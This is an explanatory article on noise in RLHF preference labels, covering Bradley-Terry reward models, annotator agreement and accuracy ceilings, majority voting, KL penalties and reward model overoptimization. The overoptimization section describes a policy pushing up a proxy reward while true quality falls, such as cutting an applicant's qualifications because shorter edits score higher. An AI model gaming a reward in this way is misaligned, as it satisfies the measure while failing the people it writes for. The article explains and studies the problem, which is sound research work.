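# Noise in preference labels: how it limits reward model accuracy and affects overoptimization

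## How preference labels become a training reward

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose. Language model developers collect many of these labels and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on it for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tone.

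The labels are noisy. Two people often choose differently on the same pair, and the same person may choose differently on a second look. Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the preference it is meant to measure.

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train language models to summarize Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. They collected comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and optimized a policy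 against the reward model.

### Collecting the labels

Suppose a user pastes in a 120-word paragraph from a job application and asks a model to improve it. The model writes a short edit, which cuts the paragraph to 60 words and drops an example, and a long edit, which keeps every point and smooths the sentences. Five annotators compare the two, and four choose the short edit.

Annotators often answer on a graded scale that runs from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually reduce this answer to a binary choice before training, so a narrow win and a clear win produce the same label. The label is also purely relative, so one response wins even if both are bad.

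Five judgments per pair is more than most datasets collect, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a four-to-one split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number. To connect that number to people's choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r for the score that the reward model gives an edit. Then

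P(short edit preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_short − r_long))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even split, a difference of 1 to a 73 percent chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring edit, and a difference of 3 to a 95 percent chance. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings determines the probability that one beats the other. The four-to-one split on the two edits corresponds to a difference of log 4, or about 1.39 (all logarithms here are natural).

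Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

loss = −log P(the chosen response is preferred) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

The loss is small when the model gives the chosen response a much higher score, and large when it gives the other one a much higher score. For the five labels on the two edits, the average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the score difference is 1.39, which reproduces the 80 percent vote share for the short edit. If the difference rises to 3, the average loss rises to 0.65, because the loss on the one label favoring the long edit grows by more than the loss on the other four shrinks. With only one label per pair, the data doesn't give that share directly, and the model has to infer it from many similar pairs in which short edits beat long ones about four times in five.

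*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of the 80 percent probability. Under this interpretation, every response has a true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and then chooses consistently. The randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula follows if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The paper also notes that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the comparison itself. A fitted reward model therefore does not show whether one person in five prefers long edits or everyone picks the wrong edit one time in five.

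The plain formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero when one response is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people misclick on easy cases too. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent.

### Accuracy and agreement

Developers test a reward model on preference labels held out of its training. They count how often the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. If it does so for 70 of 100 labels, its measured accuracy is 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

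Measured accuracy is computed as if every held-out label were correct. Suppose the short edit is better and the reward model scores it higher. The model then matches four labels out of five, for a measured accuracy of 80 percent, and no other model could do better, because a model can favor only one of the two edits. Its clean accuracy, the share of pairs it orders according to the intended preference, is 100 percent. Disagreement among annotators therefore limits measured accuracy however good the model is. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a talk that accompanies the textbook, calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the reward model stands in for people and its accuracy stands in for how good a policy it will train.

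Annotator agreement, or raw agreement, is the probability that two annotators choose the same response. In the example of the two edits, four of the five annotators chose the short one. Five annotators form ten pairs, and the four who chose the short edit account for six agreeing pairs. The dissenter disagrees with each of them, so raw agreement is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. This is lower than the 80 percent majority, with which it is easily confused. Agreement for a whole dataset is usually the average over all pairs of annotators. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, and the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time.

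Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Kappa is a family of statistics that correct for this, and Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, give the general form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of edits and choose the same edit 75 times. Two people flipping fair coins would match 50 times on average. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With fair coins as the baseline, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Other versions of kappa calculate the baseline from how often each annotator picks each option. If both annotators pick the edit on the left of the screen 70 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.58 and the same 75 matches give a kappa of 0.40. A kappa is therefore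 hard to interpret without knowing which baseline it uses.

### Optimizing against the reward

There are two common ways to use a reward model. The simpler is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the model writes sixteen edits of the paragraph and the user sees one. This shifts the distribution of responses the user sees without changing the model's weights.

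The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a starting model π₀ it is

KL = the average, over responses y that π writes, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two write the same responses with the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model would rarely have written. For best-of-n sampling, researchers commonly use the formula

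KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further unit of KL therefore costs roughly 2.7 times as many samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n gets. For long texts, where any exact wording is improbable and the same response hardly ever turns up twice among the n, the formula is close.

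The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights themselves. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, over many rounds. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

training reward = r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. Its purposes were to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the policy's summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training, where its scores were more trustworthy.

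The trained policy depends strongly on β. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either edit, and the reward model learned the difference of 1.39 correctly. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes the short edit four times as often as the long one, which matches the annotators. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 4^10, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never writes the edit the fifth annotator preferred, even though the reward was learned without error.

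Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses in the right order. That is exactly true for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the sizes of the score differences also matter.

### Overoptimization

The learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy is optimized too far against such a proxy. They replaced the human annotators with a large reward model, whose score they called the gold reward and treated as the truth. They used this score to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies.

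Picture a graph with KL divergence on the horizontal axis, so that moving right means more optimization pressure, and reward on the vertical axis. Both curves start together at the left. The proxy reward climbs all the way across. The gold reward climbs more slowly, flattens, reaches a peak and then goes down. Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. (KL is a fair ruler only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more of it than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement.)

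In the running example, a reward model might learn from many pairs to score shorter edits higher. Early in training, this helps by teaching the policy to trim padding. Later, the policy starts cutting the applicant's qualifications, and the score still goes up because the edit is shorter.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns high proxy rewards even on new prompts, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the intended goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

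### Three things called label noise

The simplest kind of noise is a slip, where an annotator misreads an edit, gets tired or clicks the wrong button, and would choose differently on another try. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time.

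Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ. The fifth annotator may have read both edits carefully and wanted the example kept. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two preference datasets and traced most disagreements to differences of taste, such as how much detail a response should have, or to prompts that allowed more than one reading. Whether to call this noise depends on what the label is for. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, reserve the word for slips and unclear instructions, and call differences of taste signal. But if the target is the preference of most users, the fifth label is wrong even if the annotator meant it.

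Annotators also share biases. If the short edit misstates a date and all five annotators miss the error because the opening sentence sounds so confident, all five labels will be wrong despite perfect agreement. Lambert lists several known biases of this type, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and flattery.

Slips and differences of taste both lower agreement, and a single round of labels cannot separate them. Asking the same person again helps, because their taste should stay the same and they usually won't repeat a slip. Shared biases can leave agreement high both between people and when one person is asked twice, so finding them requires an outside check, such as looking up a date. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary story about researchers who sorted television programs by violence, using rules designed to produce agreement. Agreement was high,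 but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

A reward model that matches 70 percent of held-out labels may have learned poorly, or it may have learned nearly everything that could be learned from the labels, including the annotators' shared mistakes. The remaining questions are whether the labels or the reward model limits measured accuracy, and how label noise affects a policy optimized heavily against the resulting reward.

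## What annotator agreement implies about the highest possible accuracy

The highest accuracy a model can reach is usually higher than annotator agreement. Researchers commonly treat the two as equal, and *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found this error in research papers, university lectures and online posts. Agreement does limit the highest possible accuracy to a range, and a short calculation gives both ends.

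### The ceiling and its bounds

Take one pair of responses. Let q be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, counting everyone in the population that supplies the labels. A model that sees only the prompt and the two responses has to favor one of them. Its best choice is the majority's favorite, which matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability max(q, 1 − q). The accuracy ceiling is the average of this over all pairs, written with an E:

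C = E[max(q, 1 − q)]

Two randomly chosen annotators both pick the first response with probability q², and both pick the second with probability (1 − q)². Agreement is therefore

A = E[q² + (1 − q)²]

If 80 percent of annotators prefer the short edit of the job application, the ceiling on that pair is 80 percent and agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent. (The 60 percent in the earlier example came from a group of only five, where each person in the majority agrees with three of the other four, or 75 percent of them instead of 80.)

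To compare C and A, let d = |2q − 1| be the margin of the vote. It is 0 for an even split, 0.6 for the two edits and 1 when everyone agrees. A little algebra gives

C = (1 + E[d]) / 2 and A = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so C is at least A. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so E[d] is at most √E[d²], which equals √(2A − 1). Together these give

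A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals A when every pair is either unanimous or an even split. It reaches the upper bound when annotators split by the same margin on every pair.

| Agreement | Share of pairs that are clear, if the rest are coin tosses | Ceiling in that case | Ceiling if all pairs are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 26% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 46% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 89% |
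| 90% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose annotators agree 73 percent of the time and a reward model scores 72 percent. If annotators always agree on 46 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the model is one point below the highest possible accuracy and has little room to improve. If all pairs are equally noisy, it is 12 points below. The agreement rate alone can't show which case holds.

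Most datasets probably fall between the extremes. For example, if vote shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, agreement is 67 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent, about two-thirds of the way up the permitted range. A model's high score can also rule out the lower part of the range. If a model scores 72 percent where annotators agree 63 percent of the time, the ceiling is at least 72 percent, apart from sampling error. With 500 test labels, that error is about 4 points in either direction.

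### The nearest-neighbor bound

Statisticians call 1 − C the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor can achieve on a given kind of data. The inequality between agreement and the ceiling is a version of a result from *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967).

The nearest-neighbor rule gives a new item the label of the most similar item already labeled. With enough labeled items, the nearest one is practically identical to the new one, so the rule in effect uses one annotator's label to predict another annotator's label for the same item. Its error rate is then the chance that the two annotators disagree, which is 1 − A, where A is the agreement rate.

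Cover and Hart showed that the nearest-neighbor rule's error rate is at least the Bayes error R\* and, with unlimited data, at most 2R\*(1 − R\*). Replacing R\* with 1 − C gives the two bounds on the ceiling C. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, removed the original proof's technical conditions on the data. The inequality also implies that disagreement is at most twice the Bayes error. If annotators disagree on 27 percent of labels, even a perfect model must therefore mispredict at least 13.5 percent of all labels, or 16 percent under the exact bound 2R\*(1 − R\*).

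### From measured to clean accuracy

The ceiling implied by annotator agreement applies to accuracy measured against the noisy labels. Estimating clean accuracy, meaning accuracy against the correct labels, requires an assumption about which labels are wrong. The simplest assumption is uniform flips, where each label has the same chance p of being reversed, regardless of the pair or the model's prediction.

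Let a be the model's clean accuracy. The model matches a label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − p), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)p. Measured accuracy m is the sum:

m = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

Solving for clean accuracy gives

a = (m − p) / (1 − 2p)

Agreement of 73 percent corresponds to a flip rate of p = 0.16, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A measured accuracy of 70 percent then means a clean accuracy of (0.70 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 79 percent. Noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. At this flip rate, a 3-point gain in clean accuracy raises measured accuracy by only about 2 points.

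*TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning with language models, applied the same reasoning to labels with three possible values. Its annotators agreed 71.7 percent of the time, which implied that each was right about 83.9 percent of the time. An automatic evaluator matched the human labels 60.3 percent of the time, so its estimated accuracy against error-free labels was 68.9 percent.

When every label is equally likely to be flipped, the correction always raises a score that is already above 50 percent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows a related result: when test labels combine several people's answers, accuracy on those labels is a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth.

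This conversion can be wrong when the model and the annotators make the same mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) derives a general formula that adds a term for any tendency of the model and the annotators to give the same label more often than the correct labels alone would explain. Suppose annotators are wrong on 16 percent of pairs, the model is wrong on 30 percent, and both are wrong on 8 percent. Both are then right on 62 percent, so measured accuracy is 70 percent. The uniform-flip formula would again give a clean accuracy of 79 percent, but the model's true accuracy is 70 percent.

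This is a realistic worry for reward models, which learn from annotators who may all favor long or confident answers. In text classification tests, Cheng and colleagues found that shared errors had little effect on comparisons between models once kappa between model and human labels reached 0.5. If chance agreement is 50 percent, that kappa corresponds to a measured accuracy of 75 percent, which many reward models don't reach.

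Uniform flips are also unrealistic because people make more mistakes on close pairs. Sun and colleagues built this into their simulated annotators. The annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in true scores multiplied by a constant β. At β = 0 the labels are random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy.

When noise varies in this way, some mistakes lower a model's expected accuracy more than others. If 55 percent of annotators prefer one response and the model favors the other, its expected accuracy on that pair falls by 10 percentage points, compared with 100 if the annotators are unanimous. The gap between the model's expected accuracy and the ceiling is the sum of these reductions divided by the total number of pairs.

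The same measured accuracy can therefore correspond to very different abilities. If annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs and a model's measured accuracy is 72 percent, its clean accuracy is 82 percent when all pairs are equally noisy. If the pairs are instead a mixture of clear cases and coin tosses, the model orders 98 percent of the clear cases correctly, and the coin tosses have no majority preference to learn.

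### How a model can outperform its annotators

An annotator with a flip rate of 16 percent is right on 84 percent of pairs, but a reward model trained on labels from many such annotators can be right on nearly all pairs.

Suppose the training data contains thousands of pairs in which one edit keeps an applicant's main qualification and the other cuts it. About 84 percent of the labels favor keeping it. A reward model that learns this share ranks the better edit higher every time. The wrong labels shrink the score difference but don't change its sign. Averaging removes the annotators' inconsistency, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

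Richie and colleagues used simulated annotators to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item was described by a single number, and the probability that an annotator chose the first class rose with that number along a logistic curve. Each annotator labeled half of 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while a logistic regression trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35.

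These figures are consistent with the bounds. When the two classes are equally common, as they are on average in this simulation, kappa is 2A − 1. The ceiling, expressed as a kappa, then lies between the annotators' kappa (0.16) and its square root (0.40).

In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how noisy the annotators were, and hid from the model a variable that the annotators used. The model still beat inter-annotator agreement under a broad range of conditions, but not when the hidden variable mattered enough. A reward model would be in that position if annotators looked up facts that it couldn't check. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found 20 published systems that agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

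In essay grading, too, a model can score higher than the graders' agreement with each other. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated pairs of graders who added random errors to a true score from 0 to 10. Uto then compared an ideal model, which always output the true score, with the average of the two grades, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With small grading errors, the graders agreed with each other at 0.985 and the ideal model scored 0.990. With large errors, the graders' agreement fell to 0.48, but the ideal model still scored 0.80. Agreement between graders therefore underestimates the highest possible score most when the labels are noisiest.

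Uto also calculated the score a model would get if its errors were as large as one human grader's. In the noisiest case, that score was 0.56, which is a reasonable target for a model meant to replace a grader but far below the highest possible score.

### Majority votes and filtering

Developers can raise the highest possible accuracy by collecting several labels for each test pair and using the majority label. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right in both cases, so the highest possible accuracy rises from 80 to 89.6 percent. With five annotators, it reaches 94 percent.

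Using the majority of several labels also raises the scores of models that have not changed. The model with a clean accuracy of 79 percent scored 70 percent against single labels with a flip rate of 0.16. Against the majority of three such labels, it would score about 75 percent.

Majority voting doesn't raise the accuracy ceiling on pairs where the population is evenly split, because the majority is as random as a single vote. If annotators all agree on 46 percent of pairs and are evenly split on the other 54 percent, the ceiling stays at 73 percent however many people vote. If all pairs were equally noisy, with the same 73 percent agreement between two annotators, taking the majority of three votes would raise the ceiling from 84 to 93 percent.

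Dropping disputed pairs raises the ceiling further. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and developers keep only the pairs on which three annotators agree, 98.5 percent of the remaining labels are right. However, this discards 48 percent of the pairs. In the mixture of clear pairs and coin tosses, filtering raises the ceiling from 73 to 89 percent. Some coin tosses remain because three annotators agree on one by chance a quarter of the time.

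Filtering also changes what the test measures, because the remaining pairs are mostly easier. If scores on a benchmark rise after filtering, the cause may be cleaner labels, easier pairs or both.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, shows how filtering labels affects the highest possible accuracy. Two sources of evidence about each label agreed on 62.3 percent of the test items. The labels were right on 99.3 percent of those items and 93.5 percent of the disputed ones, so the highest possible accuracy on the full test set was 97.1 percent. Removing the disputed items would raise it by about 2 points. The best model scored only 86 percent, so label noise was not its main limitation.

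Even that ceiling is an estimate, based on one listener's judgments of 197 clips. When someone replayed clips on which the listener had disagreed with all seven other labelers, three of the listener's judgments turned out to be wrong.

### Estimating the ceiling

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the agreement rate A, but locating the highest possible accuracy between its bounds takes more than three. With only two choices, the chance that three annotators all agree is always 1 − 1.5(1 − A), whatever the mixture of clear and disputed pairs. At 73 percent agreement, it is 59.5 percent both when the dataset consists of clear pairs and coin tosses and when all pairs are equally noisy. Five labels per pair can distinguish these two extremes, because all five annotators agree on about 49 percent of pairs in the first case and about 42 percent in the second.

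Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct way to estimate the Bayes error in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* It uses soft labels, which record the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. If annotators prefer the short edit 80 percent of the time, its soft label is 0.8 and the unavoidable error on that pair is 0.2. Averaging these errors over all pairs gives the estimate, which doesn't require training a model or looking at the responses.

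The estimate is correct on average if the soft labels are exact. Researchers usually substitute the share of votes from a small group of annotators. This overestimates the ceiling because some majorities arise by chance. If the population is evenly split on a pair, the true ceiling is 50 percent, but a single annotator always gives a "majority" of 100 percent. The average majority is 75 percent with three annotators, 69 percent with five, and 56 percent even with fifty.

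Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that estimating the highest possible accuracy from how annotators' votes split on each item never gives too low a figure on average. They also showed that this upward bias shrinks roughly as 1/n with n annotators on clear items, but only as 1/√n on evenly split ones. In a set of photographs with about 50 labels each, where nearly every image was clear, the bias was at most 0.3 percentage points. It can be much larger in preference datasets, which have many close pairs and few labels for each.

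*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had panels of five professional designers compare pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. They split five to zero on 17.3 percent of pairs, four to one on 36.1 percent, and three to two on 46.6 percent. The average majority share is 74.1 percent, which the paper reports as a ceiling based on a single rater, but designers choosing at random would produce 69 percent by the same calculation.

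Agreement does not have this bias, because it compares individual votes and never picks out the larger side. The same vote counts give

A = 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 57.6 percent

Under the upper bound, then, no model could predict a single designer's choice more than about 69.5 percent of the time, well below the reported 74.1 percent.

The reported ceiling is also circular, because each designer's vote helps form the majority it is compared with. If each designer is compared with the majority of the other four, counting ties as half a match, the figure falls to 60 percent. The paper's best model scored close to that, at 61.1 percent, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as 13 points below a single rater.

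There are partial remedies. Ishida and colleagues showed that the bias disappears if a separate, reliable source identifies which response the majority favors, because the noisy vote shares are then needed only to estimate the size of the margin. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) divides the annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test the model. This removes the circularity but leaves even fewer labels for each estimate.

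Inoshita applied several estimators of the highest possible accuracy to a collection of texts labeled for emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. For seven categories of emotion, the estimates ranged from 61 to 74 percent, so the same model could appear to have plenty of room for improvement or almost none, depending on the estimator. The only claim that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of one model's errors were unavoidable.

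### Which annotators the ceiling describes

These calculations assume that each label is an independent draw from one population, and that the annotators used to estimate the highest possible accuracy come from the same population as those who labeled the test set. If the way people label changes, the estimate can become invalid even when the items are the same.

Ushio and colleagues describe a case in which one group labeled shrunken photographs, while the original labels came largely from the full-size versions. The shrunken photographs were harder to identify, so the new labelers disagreed more. The highest possible accuracy implied by their labels was lower than the accuracy an existing model had already achieved on the original labels.

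Calibrating the soft labels is not enough to make the accuracy ceiling they imply correct. Calibration means that, among items with a soft label of 0.7, the answer is yes 70 percent of the time. If developers shuffle the order of the responses in each pair, a soft label of 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but it implies a ceiling of 50 percent even if every annotator agrees on every pair.

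Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which needs one label per item from the original labeling process. It sorts the items by their soft labels and fits a non-decreasing curve to the original labels. With enough items, this recovers the correct highest possible accuracy even if the soft labels are distorted, as long as they rank the items correctly. Soft labels from a group that disagrees with the original annotators about which pairs are clear would not meet that condition.

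Preference labels can depend heavily on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two groups differed substantially on individual pairs, although they ranked the dataset's six models in the same order overall. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could therefore reach the highest possible accuracy on those labels and still fall short of the highest possible accuracy on the experts' labels.

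*Whose Gold?* also found that few public datasets allow such a comparison. In some, only one person judged each item, and others contain combined scores without the individual labels.

The ceiling also applies only when the model isn't given the annotator's identity. If one annotator in five always prefers long edits and the others always prefer short ones, a model given only the edits can match 80 percent of the labels. A model that is also given the annotator's identity can match all of them, because the disagreement is then predictable.

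Biases that all annotators share, such as trusting a confident edit that gives the wrong date, do not lower the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against the annotators' labels. The model can match every label on the affected pairs while its accuracy against the correct labels is zero, and collecting more votes from the same population won't reveal the mistake.

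## How errors in labels and rewards reach the policy in theory

Wrong labels distort the scores that a reward model learns, and errors in the scores then change which responses the policy produces. Randomly flipped labels do limited damage to the scores because they shrink the differences between them without reversing them. Optimizing a policy against a reward model with many small errors can be safer than optimizing it against one with a few very large errors.

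### What flips do to the scores

Let q again be the share of annotators who prefer the first response of a pair, and suppose that flips are uniform, with rate p. The share of labels favoring the first response is then q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to

q′ = p + (1 − 2p)q

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(q − ½). As long as p is below 50 percent, the majority's favorite stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. If 25 percent of labels are flipped, a 90 percent share becomes 70 percent.

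A reward model learns the log-odds of these shares, log [q / (1 − q)], as differences between scores. Flips shrink them unevenly:

| Share preferring the first response | Score difference without flips | Share of labels after 25% flips | Score difference after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

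The score difference shrinks by about half for close pairs and by more than three-quarters for the clearest pair in the table. At this flip rate, no pair can have a score difference above log 3, or 1.10, even if every annotator agrees.

Because the shrinkage is uneven, the labels also no longer follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If one edit beats a second 80 percent of the time and the second beats a third equally often, the formula implies that the first beats the third 94 percent of the time. Flipping 25 percent of the labels changes these shares to 65, 65 and 72 percent. Under the formula, a 65 percent share corresponds to a score difference of 0.62, and two such differences imply 78 percent for the first and third edits. The fitted scores therefore can't match all three shares exactly, but they still put the edits in the right order if annotators compare every pair equally often.

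### How many more labels it takes

Smaller margins take more labels to detect. With n labels on one kind of pair, the sampling error in the observed share is about 1/(2√n) when the share is near ½. The margin is (1 − 2p)(q − ½), so n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)² to keep the margin equally large relative to the sampling error.

For example, if 60 percent of annotators prefer the short edit, it takes about 100 labels to put the expected share two standard errors above an even split. If 25 percent of the labels are flipped, it takes about 400, or four times as many. The multiplier is 1.6 for a flip rate of 10 percent and 25 for a flip rate of 40 percent. It is larger for pairs on which more annotators agree, but the totals stay small. With 25 percent flips, a 90 percent share takes about 21 labels instead of two or three.

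*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proved a related guarantee for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. If developers know the flip rate p and correct the loss for it, roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones are enough to guarantee the same performance. The correction also works for training reward models.

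Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed ordinary losses with no correction for label noise. In their theory, the effect of flipped labels depends on how well the model's internal representations separate examples with opposite preferences. With good separation and enough labels, accuracy on new examples stays nearly perfect until the flip rate p approaches 50 percent. With poor separation, the number of labels their guarantee requires grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2p)². Tests on Llama models showed the same contrast between well-separated and poorly separated data.

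### Smaller scores and the KL penalty

More labels don't undo the shrinkage. Even with unlimited data, ordinary training with 25 percent of the labels flipped gives the two edits a score difference of 0.62 instead of 1.39.

This strengthens the effect of a fixed KL penalty. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the ideal policy wrote the short edit about a million times as often as the long one. With the flipped labels, the ratio falls to about 490 to one. The change hardly matters for a choice between two edits, but across a whole range of responses it keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

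An experiment that compares clean and noisy labels at the same β therefore changes both the quality of the reward and the optimization pressure. A policy trained on noisy labels might even overoptimize less because it has moved less from the reference policy. Lowering β compensates only in part, since label flips shrink large reward differences more than small ones.

### From accuracy to real gains

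The second step starts from a reward model that already has errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyzed a simple case:

proxy reward = gold reward + error

Both terms have a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the error is independent of the gold reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold. Its square is the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance:

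ρ² = Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

Clean accuracy depends only on ρ. If U is the difference in gold reward between two randomly drawn responses, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, then the difference in their proxy rewards, scaled the same way, is ρU + √(1 − ρ²)W, where W is an independent standard normal variable. The point (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

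The gold reward favors the first response when the point lies to the right of the vertical axis. The proxy favors it when the point lies on one side of a second line through the origin, at an angle of arccos ρ to the vertical axis. Gold and proxy disagree in the two opposite wedges between these lines, which take up a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of all directions. This gives

clean accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

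Wen and colleagues expressed the accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but this closed form is equivalent.

The same correlation determines how much of a high proxy reward reflects gold reward. If a response's proxy reward is c above average, its expected gold reward is ρ²c above average. A high proxy reward usually reflects both quality and error, and selecting for it selects for both in proportion to their variances. This is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean. Similarly, the student with the top mark on one exam will probably do slightly worse on the next.

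| Clean accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of proxy gain that is real (ρ²) | Gold gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

The last column uses the standard result that the highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect reward, this is the gain in gold reward. With a clean accuracy of 70 percent, the selected response is on average 1.77 proxy standard deviations above the mean, which equals 3.00 gold standard deviations because the error widens the proxy's spread. About 35 percent of that increase, or 1.04 gold standard deviations, is a real gain in gold reward.

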